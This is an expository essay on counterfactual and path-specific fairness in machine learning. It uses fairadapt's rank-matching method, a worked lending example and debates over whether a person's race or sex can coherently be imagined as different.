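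Another proposal treats the groups symmetrically. The lender adjusts every record to both baselines and joins the two sets of features. The woman with 15 years and 45 thousand and the man with 16 years and 52 thousand have the same joined record, (16, 52, 15, 45). One model uses this record to predict the label adjusted to the men's baseline, another uses it to predict the label adjusted to the women's baseline, and the final prediction is their unweighted average. Both groups now share the disadvantages of randomisation.

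An equal average of the predictions is not the most accurate one when the groups differ in size. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that the best counterfactually fair predictor combines an accurate model's predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual records. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes such a method, which weights each prediction by the probability of the corresponding attribute value.

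An example shows why those weights minimise the squared error. Suppose a person's chance of repaying is 0.80 as a man and 0.70 as a woman, and counterfactual fairness requires a single prediction c for both. If three quarters of applicants are men, the extra error is 0.75(0.80 − c)² + 0.25(0.70 − c)², which is smallest at c = 0.775 rather than at the equal average of 0.75. This calculation measures error against actual repayment, however, whereas fairadapt's average predicts adjusted labels. A lender who thinks the actual outcomes reflect discrimination may not mind the difference.

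### How much do the results vary?

Plečko and colleagues added a function to the package that repeats the adjustment many times to measure how much the results change. They tried it on the COMPAS data, using 6,000 of the 7,214 people for training and the rest for testing. All the features that race affects in their graph are counts or categories, so adjusting each one involves a random draw.

They ran 50 repetitions for each of two sources of uncertainty. To measure sampling error, they used the bootstrap, which resamples the original training set with replacement in each repetition. To measure the effect of random assignment, they repeated only the assignment. More data would reduce the sampling error, but the effect of random assignment would remain even with unlimited data.

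They then measured, for each person, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the predicted probability of reoffending. The plotted distances range from roughly 0.1 to 0.5, so the prediction for the people most affected could be 0.2 in one repetition and 0.7 in another. They also measured how often two people swapped places in the ranking and how much the set of people above a given risk threshold changed.

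The published code doesn't fully separate the two sources of variation. It trains one random forest on each of the 50 resampled training sets, then uses the same 50 forests for both comparisons. The variation attributed to random assignment therefore includes some sampling error from the forests and probably overstates the effect of the random draws.

### Decisions that depend on a draw

An analyst could make each person's prediction more stable by averaging it over many repetitions, but Plečko and colleagues advise against this because the averaged predictions may no longer satisfy the fairness criterion. They conclude that users must accept some randomness for individuals to get fairness between groups.

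Two women with identical records can apply on the same day and get different decisions because of the random draw, not because of anything the lender knows about them. The lender also can't honestly tell the rejected woman that she would have had no degree as a man, because it knows only that this had a five-in-six chance of being true. If the software makes a new draw each time, she could apply again and might get a different decision, so the lender would at least have to store the first draw and reuse it.

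The best argument for the random draw is that the alternatives also treat someone arbitrarily. If the lender leaves the data unchanged for every woman without a degree, it denies the adjustment to all the women who would have had a degree. A draw gives each of them the same chance. This argument is stronger for a scarce good, such as a university place, than for a prediction of reoffending, where a person could stay in prison because of a random number.

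More detailed data can often make the draw unnecessary. Plečko and Meinshausen compare a continuous variable with a version that records only whether it is above zero. The continuous version gives everyone an exact rank, while the yes-or-no version discards the ranks within each category. A lender should therefore record salaries instead of salary bands, and a university should keep exam scores instead of pass-or-fail results. More detail doesn't help with features that are discrete to begin with, such as marital status or the number of previous convictions.

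### More than two groups

The package accepts only protected attributes with two values and gives an error for any others, so the COMPAS analysis divides people into white and non-white and ranks Black, Hispanic and Asian people together. A person's adjusted number of prior offences therefore depends partly on how many people from each of these groups are in the data.

Plečko and Meinshausen wrote in 2019 that extending the method to more groups would be straightforward, and the algorithm supports this, since each group needs only its own ranks and a common baseline. An analyst could run the package separately for each group against the same baseline. A continuous attribute, such as a measure of socioeconomic status, would be harder because it doesn't divide people into groups. Plečko and colleagues left attributes with more than two values to future work. As of August 2026, the latest version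 in the package's changelog, *fairadapt 1.0.0*, was the one Plečko and Bennett (2024) published in September 2024, and the changelog lists no change that removes the restriction to two groups. Both methods by Fernandes Machado and colleagues also assume two groups.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows any number of groups and needs no baseline, but adjusts a finished model's predictions instead of the features. In the paper's example of predicting students' grades, the method finds the rank of a student's predicted grade among students of the same group and underlying ability. It then looks up the predicted grade at that rank in every group and averages these grades, weighted by group size. Because the method assumes that predictions vary continuously, it needs no random draw to break ties.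 Like fairadapt, it needs each student's group at prediction time, but it also needs a way to infer ability from the recorded features. Because it doesn't change the features, it produces no fair twin to show the student.

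## Which effects of the protected attribute are removed, and who decides?

So far the lender has removed every effect of sex on education, salary and repayment. Another lender might accept education as a good reason for a higher score, even if men have more of it on average, and want to correct only for employers who underpay women. Fairadapt lets users exempt chosen variables from the adjustment, and related methods let them exempt individual paths through the causal graph.

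### Direct, indirect and spurious association

A direct effect of sex on repayment follows the arrow from sex to repayment, while an indirect effect passes through other variables, such as education or salary. Sex and repayment can also have a spurious association, which is not an effect of sex. It arises when something else influences both, or when the way the lender collected its records links them. For example, if the lender recently advertised to young women, its female customers will be younger than its male ones. If young people default more often, the women will too, because of their age rather than their sex.

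Spurious association can hide a real effect. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give an example in which the protected attribute is a past conviction, which some US states forbid employers to hold against applicants. In their invented data, half the applicants are men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires at these rates:

| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
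|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |

The employer is less willing to hire people with a conviction, even though it hires 5.95% of them overall and 5.15% of people without one. The overall rates are close because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man, and the employer prefers men. If convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5% of the people who had one and 12.5% of those who did not.

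Fairadapt leaves spurious association in place because it doesn't change variables that the protected attribute does not affect. If the baseline group is people without convictions, fairadapt would raise the hiring rate to 20% among convicted men and 5% among convicted women. The overall rate would then be 19.85% for people with convictions and 5.15% for people without. Removing the effect of convictions would therefore increase the parity gap from 0.8 to 14.7 percentage points. The remaining gap comes from the employer's preference for men, and the analyst could remove it only by also treating sex as a protected attribute.

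Real datasets have the same problem. In the census data that Plečko and Meinshausen used, women are more likely than men to be in their early twenties and more likely to be Black. They attributed this to how the sample was drawn. Before running fairadapt, they kept only white people and randomly dropped men until the ages matched, which left 26,052 of the 48,842 people. Plečko and colleagues list correcting spurious association as future work.

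### Measuring the effect along a path

Let a′ be the baseline value of the protected attribute, a the other value, and M a variable that lies between A and the outcome Y. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome a person would have if A were a but M had the value it would have taken under a′. Writing 𝔼 for an average, to distinguish it from education E, the natural direct and indirect effects are

NDE = 𝔼[Y(a, M(a′))] − 𝔼[Y(a′)]
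NIE = 𝔼[Y(a)] − 𝔼[Y(a, M(a′))].

They add up to the total effect, 𝔼[Y(a)] − 𝔼[Y(a′)].

If salary is treated as the outcome in the lender's example, sex can affect it directly or through education. Men earn 42 thousand on average and women earn 36 thousand. Women with the men's average of 14 years of education would earn 10 + 2 × 14 = 38 thousand. The direct effect of being a woman is therefore 38 − 42 = −4 thousand, and the indirect effect through education is 36 − 38 = −2 thousand.

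Nabi and Shpitser connect the direct effect to a US appeals court's description of employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". They read this as changing a woman's sex while keeping her qualifications the same, which is what the natural direct effect measures.

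A path-specific effect generalises this idea. It sets the attribute to a along the chosen paths and to a′ along all the others. The effect of sex on repayment along A → S → Y alone, for example, is

𝔼[Y(a′, E(a′), S(a, E(a′)))] − 𝔼[Y(a′)].

If the graph is right and has no hidden confounders, the lender can compute this from ordinary records as

Σₑ,ₛ 𝔼[Y | a′, e, s] P(s | a, e) P(e | a′) − 𝔼[Y | a′].

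The lender starts with the men's education, assigns them the salaries of women with the same education, and predicts repayment as it would for men. It then subtracts men's actual average repayment from this prediction.

Not every path-specific effect can be computed this way. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) derived graphical conditions under which data from controlled experiments are enough to estimate one. The main obstacle is a variable that needs two values at once, called a "recanting witness". Suppose the lender objects to the path A → E → S → Y but accepts A → E → Y. To isolate the first path, a woman's education would have to take one value when it affects her salary and another when it affects repayment. The lender would need to know how people's education as women relates to their education as men, but even an experiment can show only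 one of the two for each person.

Stronger assumptions can overcome this obstacle. Quantile preservation gives an answer because it pairs each woman's actual education with one counterfactual value, though the assumption can't be tested. Alternatively, if repayment is the sum of separate contributions from education and salary, and salary is linear in education, the average effect is the same however actual and counterfactual values are paired.

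Hidden confounders are another obstacle, because the direct effect generally can't be computed if an unmeasured factor influences both M and Y. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing factor, calculating bounds on the effect, or controlling a broader effect that includes additional paths. The broader effect is useful only if the effects along its paths have the same sign, because otherwise they could cancel out and hide the discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser reject a proposal by Zhang, Wu and Wu to delete arrows from the graph until the effect can be computed, calling this "redefining success".

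### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues consider it tedious to judge every path separately, so they label variables instead. One label, "resolving", marks variables whose dependence on the protected attribute the analyst accepts. Their example is department choice, from a study of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After accounting for department, women had a slightly higher admission rate.

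A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. One department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 75% of men and 25% of women apply to the first department, the university admits 50% of men and 30% of women. The direct effect of sex is zero, and the whole 20-percentage-point gap passes through department choice. If department choice is labelled resolving, the university has nothing to correct. Plečko and Meinshausen justify this label by arguing that everybody is free to choose a department. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from certain subjects might reject it.

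Kilbertus and colleagues call this approach the "skeptic viewpoint", because it treats every path from the protected attribute to the prediction as a problem unless a resolving variable blocks it. They contrast it with a "benevolent viewpoint", which accepts every path except those that pass through a proxy. A proxy is a variable such as a person's name, appearance or language spoken at home, which depends on the protected attribute and should not affect the prediction. A prediction Ŷ is free of proxy discrimination if changing the proxy P would not change its distribution:

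P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

One advantage of proxies is that the name on a job application is much easier to change than the applicant's sex. If reviewers rate an application 3 points lower when it carries a woman's name, the employer can add 3 points to those ratings before using them. But it can't measure this effect simply by comparing average ratings for men's and women's names, since sex may also affect the ratings in other ways.

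If education is a resolving variable, a lender with no data on sex still cannot correct salaries for the direct effect of sex. In Kilbertus and colleagues' linear example, the lender would have to ignore salary and so lose the acceptable information it contains.

### The lender's applicant with education resolving

Fairadapt leaves the values of resolving variables unchanged and adjusts the other variables that A affects as usual. This computes what each person's features would have been if A had taken its baseline value and the resolving variables had kept their actual values.

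If education is resolving, the lender's applicant keeps her 15 years of education, and her adjusted salary is 50 thousand instead of 52 thousand. Forgetting to use her adjusted education would give the same figure, but here the lender intends it, because it no longer wants to credit her with an extra year.

| Resolving variables | Adjusted education | Adjusted salary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 years | 52 thousand |
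| Education | 15 years | 50 thousand |
| Salary | 16 years | 45 thousand |
| Education and salary | 15 years | 45 thousand |

With education resolving, the gap that remains between women's average adjusted salary of 40 thousand and men's 42 is deliberate too.

A resolving variable blocks every path that runs through it. If salary is the only resolving variable, the lender therefore also accepts the part of the salary gap that comes from education, even though it considers the effect of sex on education unfair.

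### From demographic parity to calibration

The choice of resolving variables also determines which group criterion the predictions satisfy. If nothing is resolving and the protected attribute is a root of the graph, the predictions satisfy demographic parity. If every feature is resolving, the features don't change, and a model that estimates the true probabilities from them is calibrated when the protected attribute affects the outcome only through those features. In the lender's graph, sex also affects repayment directly. Fairadapt would still remove that effect from the labels, so the predictions might not match women's actual repayment rates.

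Plečko and Meinshausen illustrate the range between these extremes with simulated data. Each of five independent features has a mean 0.25 lower in one group than in the other, and the log-odds of a positive outcome are the sum of the five. Each feature labelled resolving therefore preserves another 0.25 of the difference in average log-odds. As they labelled more features resolving, the predictions became more accurate and better calibrated, but the parity gap grew.

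In the package's simulated admissions data, adjustment with no variable labelled resolving reduced the parity gap in final scores from 0.70 to 0.07. When Plečko and colleagues labelled the admissions test resolving, the gap fell only to 0.30. The test accounts for so much of the gap partly because gender affects earlier achievement, which affects the test. A university that labels the test resolving therefore also accepts gender's influence on the test through earlier achievement, even though it adjusts achievement itself.

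### How a resolving variable can bring the disparity back

Plečko and Meinshausen warn against pairing adjusted features with original labels. They use a linear model to show that this warning applies even when the resolving variable has no effect on the outcome. The following example uses a version of their model with round numbers.

A lender wants to predict how much customers will repay each year. On average, customers repay a tenth of their salary and men earn 10 thousand more than women, so men repay 1 thousand more. The lender also records whether customers applied online, which 75% of men and 25% of women did. Applying online has no effect on salary or repayment, and the lender labels it a resolving variable.

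After adjustment, women's salaries have the same distribution as men's, but the original labels still show men repaying 1 thousand more. Adjusted salary can't explain that difference, but applying online can explain part of it because it is correlated with being a man. With equal numbers of men and women, a linear regression on adjusted salary and online application predicts 0.5 thousand more for people who applied online. The share who did so is 50 percentage points higher among men, so their average prediction is 0.25 thousand higher. A quarter of the disparity has returned through a variable that doesn't affect repayment. If all the men and none of the women had applied online, the whole disparity would have returned.

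These predictions still pass the basic fairness test for resolving variables. If everyone applied online, or nobody did, changing a person's sex would not change the prediction. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore add a condition on what they call the resolver-induced parity gap. With R for the resolving variables and R(1) for their values under A = 1, it is

𝔼[Ŷ(A = 0) − Ŷ(A = 1)] ≤ 𝔼[Y(A = 0) − Y(A = 0, R = R(1))].

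The left side is the parity gap in the predictions, and the right side is the gap in actual outcomes that the resolving variables cause. Applying online causes no gap in repayment, so the right side is zero and a parity gap of 0.25 thousand violates the condition. If the lender instead predicted salary, with education as the resolving variable, the right side would be 42 − 40 = 2 thousand.

Both training options that Plečko and Meinshausen recommend satisfy the condition, at least with accurate models. Adjusted labels no longer contain the disparity, so online applications don't help a model predict them. A model trained on the original features and labels can predict the disparity from salary, so online applications don't improve its predictions either. The second option can fail if the analyst leaves salary out of the training data, because the model would then use online applications as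 a substitute.

The condition covers predicted probabilities, but not yes-or-no decisions based on them. Suppose the resolving variables justify average repayment probabilities of 58% for men and 42% for women. If the probabilities vary little within each sex, a lender who approves everyone above 50% will approve almost all the men and almost none of the women. The gap in approval rates would be far larger than the 16-point gap in probabilities that the resolving variables caused.

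### Choosing arrows instead of variables

Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that either choice of label for a variable can be wrong. In their example, race affects prior convictions both directly and through policing. Suppose that part of the difference in convictions arises because police watch Black people more closely. An analyst might want to remove the effect through policing but keep the direct effect. Labelling convictions as resolving would keep both effects, and adjusting convictions in the normal way would remove both.

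The proposed extension lets the analyst choose, for each direct cause of a variable (each arrow into it), whether to correct that cause's influence. When computing the variable's new value, the algorithm uses the adjusted values of the causes chosen for correction and the actual values of the others. To correct only for policing, it would look up each Black person's new number of convictions among Black people with the adjusted level of policing.

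In the lender's example, the analyst might consider the effect of sex on education unfair but accept its direct effect on salary. The applicant's education then rises from 15 to 16 years. Women with 16 years of education earn 42 thousand on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so her salary becomes 47 thousand, one standard deviation above that average. No choice of resolving variables gives this result. Plečko and Meinshausen described the extension to path-specific effects in 2019, but their 2024 paper with Bennett still lists it among the features to add to the package.

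Chiappa and Gillam (2018) had already proposed a similar correction in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, and Chiappa published a later version in 2019. They require that a decision be the same as it would have been if the person's protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. Their method follows the usual three-step counterfactual calculation, but sets A to its baseline only for the unfair arrows. In a linear model, this amounts to subtracting the path-specific effect from an ordinary prediction. For more complicated relationships, they estimate the noise with deep learning.

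A linear version of this method keeps the 5 thousand by which the applicant out-earns similar women, instead of her rank. If the lender corrects only the direct effect of sex on salary, the linear version changes her salary to 49 thousand, compared with 50 thousand under fairadapt.

### Constraining the effect instead of correcting the features

Nabi and Shpitser constrain the model rather than change the person's features. They look for a "fair world", a probability distribution as close as possible to the real one but with the unfair path-specific effect inside a narrow range. They fit the model by maximum likelihood under that constraint.

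They tried this on the COMPAS data, treating the direct effect of race as unfair and the effect through prior convictions as fair. In the unconstrained model, being Black instead of white multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Restricting this figure to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model instead reduced accuracy to 64.0%.

Accuracy fell much more on the census data. Nabi and Shpitser wanted to remove both the direct effect of sex on income and all the effects through marital status. Together, these effects multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16 for men compared with women. The constraint brought this multiplier close to 1 but reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%.

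This loss is partly due to how the method handles new people. Their records come from the real world and still contain the unfair effects, so the constrained model can't use all of their features as they are. Nabi and Shpitser deal with this by averaging over the affected features. In the census example, the final prediction uses only a person's sex, age and nationality, not their education or occupation. Two women of the same age and nationality get the same prediction, even if one is a surgeon and the other has no job.

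Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss of information unavoidable, because using the data "as effectively as possible" makes the predictions discriminatory. Chiappa and Gillam object that their method discards fair information along with the unfair. The objection seems right if the correction is accurate, since a surgeon's record still contains useful information after the effect of sex is removed. But correcting individual records requires stronger assumptions about individuals than averaging does. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) derives explicit formulas for the most accurate predictor under such a constraint. These formulas adjust the unconstrained predictor.

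A constraint on an average effect is also weaker than fairadapt's criterion. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that predictions satisfying their criterion have no natural direct effect, but predictions with no natural direct effect don't always satisfy the criterion. If being a woman raised the scores of half the women by 10 points and lowered those of the other half by 10, the average effect would be zero even though sex affected every woman's score.

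### Who should label the paths?

Most of this literature leaves the choice to people who know the field. Nabi and Shpitser call it a "domain specific issue" and point out that a fitness test may be appropriate when hiring construction workers but not accountants. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that physical strength could be a resolving variable for a physical job but not for admission to an athletics programme. Plečko and colleagues leave the decision to social scientists familiar with the data.

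Domain knowledge can show what causes a disparity, but not who should bear its consequences. Nabi and Shpitser assumed, for illustration, that the effect of prior convictions was fair, while Plečko and Meinshausen's policing example gives a reason to doubt this. A criminologist could estimate how much of the difference in convictions comes from policing, but whether a court should disregard that part is a moral and political question.

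*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) argues that society may accept responsibility for certain consequences of ethnicity, such as less education or living in a particular area, and decide to keep them out of decisions about individuals. Since these consequences also have other causes, society has to negotiate who is responsible for what. This negotiation defines a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, and the paper argues that predictions should be based on what people would be like in it.

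In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) define the desired world as one where the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. They cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and argue that, because many laws forbid discrimination based on protected attributes, it doesn't matter which path an effect follows. On this view, the lender may not exempt education, and the applicant's adjusted values should be 16 years and 52 thousand.

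One advantage of this rule is that nobody can weaken it by relabelling variables. A lender that can choose its own resolving variables can label every feature resolving, leave them all unchanged, and still say that it uses a causal fairness method. Even an honest lender has an incentive to accept the paths that make its predictions more accurate.

The legal argument for the rule is less convincing. The US court's phrase "everything else had been the same" supports almost the opposite conclusion, because a test that holds the employee's other characteristics fixed detects only the direct effect. A ban on discrimination doesn't by itself settle whether every indirect effect counts as discrimination. The rule also gives strange results when a feature describes what someone wants or can physically do. A university can't sensibly treat a woman who applied for English as if she had applied for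 engineering, and a construction firm needs workers whose actual strength, not their adjusted strength, is enough to lift the materials.

A reasonable compromise is to start from the skeptic viewpoint, remove every effect by default, and make anyone who wants an exemption argue for it in public. The lender would then have to explain why education should count, and could show how much the exemption lowers the applicant's adjusted record, which is by one year of education and 2 thousand of salary. The people affected, or a regulator acting for them, should be able to reject the exemption, because it benefits the lender and leaves them worse off.

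## Can anyone know what a person's features would have been?

Fairadapt's adjusted record for the lender's applicant shows 16 years of education and a salary of 52 thousand, instead of her actual 15 years and 45 thousand. She would have had those figures as a man only if quantile preservation holds, meaning she would have kept her rank in each variable among people with the same direct causes.

The structural causal model computes each variable as V = g_V(U, pa(V)), from a rank and the direct causes. Had A been 0, the variable would have been

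V(A = 0) = g_V(U′, pa(V)(A = 0)),

where U′ is the rank the person would have had in that case. Quantile preservation says that U′ = U for every person and every variable.

### Two answers that fit the same data

The lender's data show how education varies among women and among men, but not how U′ relates to U, because each applicant is recorded under only one value of A. The figure of 16 years assumes that the applicant would have kept her education rank of 0.84 as a man. If ranks instead reversed, so that U′ = 1 − U, her rank as a man would have been 0.16, and she would have had 12 years.

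Keeping ranks turns a woman's education E into E + 1, and reversing them turns it into 27 − E. Women's education has a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 2, so both formulas give the men's distribution, with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2. Neither a larger sample nor an experiment that could assign sex at random would help to choose between the formulas, since each participant would still have only one sex.

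The same freedom exists for salary, so the men's data are compatible with very different records for this one woman:

| Education rank | Salary rank | Education as a man | Salary as a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 16 years | 52 thousand |
| Kept | Reversed | 16 years | 40 thousand |
| Reversed | Kept | 12 years | 44 thousand |
| Reversed | Reversed | 12 years | 32 thousand |

If the lender approves everyone with an adjusted salary above 40 thousand, it approves about 61% of women whether it keeps both ranks or reverses both. But about 78% of all women would be approved under one rule and rejected under the other.

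It is much more plausible that ranks would have changed somewhat than that the best-educated women would have been the worst-educated men. Suppose the correlation between a woman's rank among women and the rank she would have had among men is 0.7. Women with 15 years of education would then have averaged 15.4 years as men, though most would have had between about 13 and 18. Women with 11 years would have averaged 12.6, while fairadapt gives them 12. Fairadapt would overestimate how much education well-educated women would have had as men and underestimate it for poorly educated women, but the data would look the same as if its estimates were right.

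For yes-or-no features, the data at least limit what the answer could be. In the earlier example, 40% of women and 50% of men have a degree, and fairadapt gives each woman without a degree a one-in-six chance of receiving one. The true share of women without a degree who would have had one as men could be anything from one sixth to five sixths. Quantile preservation always produces the lower limit. At the upper limit, every woman with a degree would have lacked one as a man.

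Bothmann and colleagues, whose method also matches ranks, accept that nobody can identify the effect of a protected attribute on one individual, so they claim only "quasi-individual" fairness for their method.

### A guarantee at two levels

Plečko and Meinshausen concede that their assumption is untestable even in principle, so they prove separately what holds with it and what holds without it. Let R be the resolving variables, r any values for them, and u a person's ranks. For any model trained on the adjusted data, their theorem has two parts:

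- Individual level: Ŷ(A = a, R = r, U = u) = Ŷ(A = a′, R = r, U = u). Each person's prediction stays the same when A changes. This requires quantile preservation.
- Population level: Ŷ(A = a, R = r) and Ŷ(A = a′, R = r) have the same distribution. This holds even if quantile preservation is false.

Both parts assume a correct causal graph with no hidden confounders, and both ignore errors in estimating the ranks.

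When there are no resolving variables, fairadapt gives a woman with ranks u the record that the model's equations produce for A = 0 and u. If she would have kept those ranks as a man, she would have had this same record, so the predictor must return the same prediction for her as a woman and as a man.

Without this assumption, she could have had different ranks, u′, as a man. Her record as a man may then differ from her adjusted record, and so may the predictions made from them. But across all women, the ranks in u are uniform and independent of one another, and so are the ranks in u′. Putting either set through the same equations therefore produces the same distribution of records. The distribution of adjusted records is correct for women as a group, even if each woman's own adjusted record is wrong.

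When nothing is resolving and the protected attribute is a root of the graph, this population guarantee amounts to demographic parity.

If both ranks reverse, the lender scores the applicant on 16 years and 52 thousand, although as a man she would have had 12 years and 32 thousand. Counterfactual fairness fails badly for her, while the approval rates for men and women remain equal. A regulator could confirm the equal rates by counting approvals, but no audit could find the failure.

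### Five arguments for keeping ranks

Plečko and Meinshausen give five reasons to consider quantile preservation sensible in this setting. One is that rank matching changes each variable as little as possible. That is an attractive principle for editing people's records, but the effects of discrimination don't tend to be minimal.

Ordinary counterfactual reasoning doesn't favour the smallest change either. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss a well-known example from philosophy. Many people would accept that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, even though a world in which the button failed would resemble ours far more. Which world counts as closest depends on which kind of similarity matters, and calculating the smallest change to a person's salary can't tell us that.

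Another argument is based on what each rule would do if the difference between the groups shrank to nothing. If men's and women's education had the same mean and spread, rank matching would leave every record unchanged, which seems right because there would be no difference to correct. Reversal would still turn a woman two years above the average into a man two years below it, which is a good reason to reject it. But many other rules also leave every record unchanged when there is no gap, including one that shuffles ranks more thoroughly as the gap grows. Identical distributions also don't prove that sex has no effect on individuals, because it could raise some people's education and lower other people's by the same amount.

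Rank matching also preserves order. If two women have the same education and one earns more, she will still earn more after the adjustment. For continuous variables, this is little more than a restatement of the assumption, so it can't support it. The order is also preserved only among people who are alike in everything that comes before the variable in the graph. A woman with 11 years of education and a salary of 44 thousand earns less than the lender's applicant, yet her adjusted salary is 52.4 thousand, slightly more than the applicant's 52 thousand, because she ranked higher among women with her own level of education than the applicant did among women with hers.

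In the best of the five arguments, Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that the noise terms represent real but unrecorded characteristics, and that many genetic, parenting and societal factors would have been the same if a given woman had been born male. This is the only one of the five that is a claim about how the world works, and it is surely true of some factors. Parenting is a doubtful example, since parents may treat sons and daughters differently.

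However, a person's rank could change even if their traits stayed exactly the same. Suppose that two independent traits, skill and assertiveness, determine how far people's salaries lie above or below the average for their education. Employers reward skill in everyone, but they reward assertiveness in men and penalise it equally strongly in women. In standardised units, a man's position depends on skill plus assertiveness and a woman's on skill minus assertiveness. If the traits follow normal distributions with equal variance, these two quantities are statistically independent. A woman's salary rank would then not help predict her rank as a man, even though neither of her traits would have changed. A lender might hope to correct this kind of double standard.

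Finally, Plečko and Meinshausen appeal to intuition about very successful people. They think it would be hard to defend a counterfactual world as fair if such people lost their high ranks in it. Many readers will agree, but the intuition is about what people deserve, and the world that would have come about could be unfair. The intuition is also harder to accept for people with low ranks, since the same rule keeps a woman at the 10th percentile even if she is there because employers held her back more than they held back other women.

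As a convention, rank matching has several advantages. It gives women credit for being ahead of other women, makes no unnecessary changes and treats people with similar backgrounds consistently. Someone who wants only these advantages could avoid counterfactuals altogether by using the ranks themselves as a model's inputs. In an appendix, Plečko and Meinshausen describe ranks as a level playing field, because they carry information about the outcome but are independent of the protected attribute. A model that used them could satisfy demographic parity without any claim about what anybody would have earned. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that it had treated her like a man who was equally far ahead of comparable men, but not that she would have had that man's features if she had been male.

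### Can sex or race change while the person stays the same?

Nobody can find out which record the applicant would have had as a man, and some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that the question has a definite answer. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that counterfactual comparisons alone can't detect discrimination, because calling an act discrimination both describes and condemns it. Anyone who uses the word therefore needs an account of what the social category is and a moral theory of how to treat people given what it is.

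*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies this argument to causal graphs. It questions modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one mechanism in a model and leave the others unchanged. The lender relies on this assumption when it sets A to 0 and keeps using the same equations for education and salary. Modularity makes sense if sex is a separate trait that causes other things, but not if some of the supposed effects are part of what sex is.

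Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. They think attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than effects of a separate property of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass on Sundays, a modular model would have to treat "Catholic" as the same category with the same remaining effects. Similarly, more men than women apply to mathematics departments, and people associate mathematics with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think such patterns are part of the social meaning of sex, so a model that removes them and keeps "sex" unchanged is no longer about sex as we know it.

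To explain why the social meaning matters, they ask what would be wrong with rejecting university applicants who have attached earlobes. It would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would lack the special wrongness of sex discrimination, because earlobes have no bearing on how people fare elsewhere in life. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and treated as a lesser type in many areas of life, rejecting them would become discrimination in the serious sense. So the patterns that a causal graph draws as effects of sex are the reason sex is worth making a protected category.

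This seems right about why sex discrimination matters, but it is a stronger objection to some uses of feature adjustment than to others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that one can imagine changing a single individual, such as a Catholic who stops going to Mass, without changing what Catholicism is. The lender is also asking about a single individual, and compares the applicant with men in today's society, so the lender doesn't have to imagine a world in which the categories are different.

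The objection is harder to answer when the lender treats education as a resolving variable, leaving it unadjusted, and corrects only the other features. The lender then has to distinguish sex from education, which may be impossible if women's schooling is partly what it means to be a woman in that society. A lender that removes all the effects of sex doesn't have to make this distinction.

Kasirzadeh and Smart instead question what an analyst changes when changing someone's race. They distinguish three broad views of race. Sceptics hold that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and power created races, and that the concept is worth keeping to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense can't be varied apart from that purpose. The remaining view, that race is a set of biological traits, would allow the change but is scientifically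 outdated.

The step about constructivism is the weak one, because something can be a product of history and still differ from person to person. Citizenship does, and we can sensibly ask how someone's life would have gone with another passport. Kasirzadeh and Smart also wrongly describe counterfactual fairness as holding all of a person's other features constant. But they ask a better question when they ask how the analyst knows which features don't depend on race. Their practical advice is only that designers should state which view of race they have adopted, whom they consulted and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

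Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, and that the puzzle about whether someone would still be the same person is a distraction. Weinberger adds that imagining a lifelong change of race is usually a mistake, because a job candidate who had lived her whole life as a member of another race would probably never have applied for that job. Fairadapt models such a lifelong change because it is meant to correct disadvantages that began at school. If the lender's applicant had been born male, she might not have wanted a loan, so her adjusted record describes a man who might never have applied for one.

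### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, reply by proposing to change how somebody else perceives a person's trait, rather than the trait itself. An analyst can manipulate this perception, and the manipulation happens at a specific time, so everything earlier in the person's life stays as it was.

Experiments on hiring seem to work in this way. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) cites the best-known one, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview, a difference the researchers could measure without imagining how any applicant's life might have gone differently.

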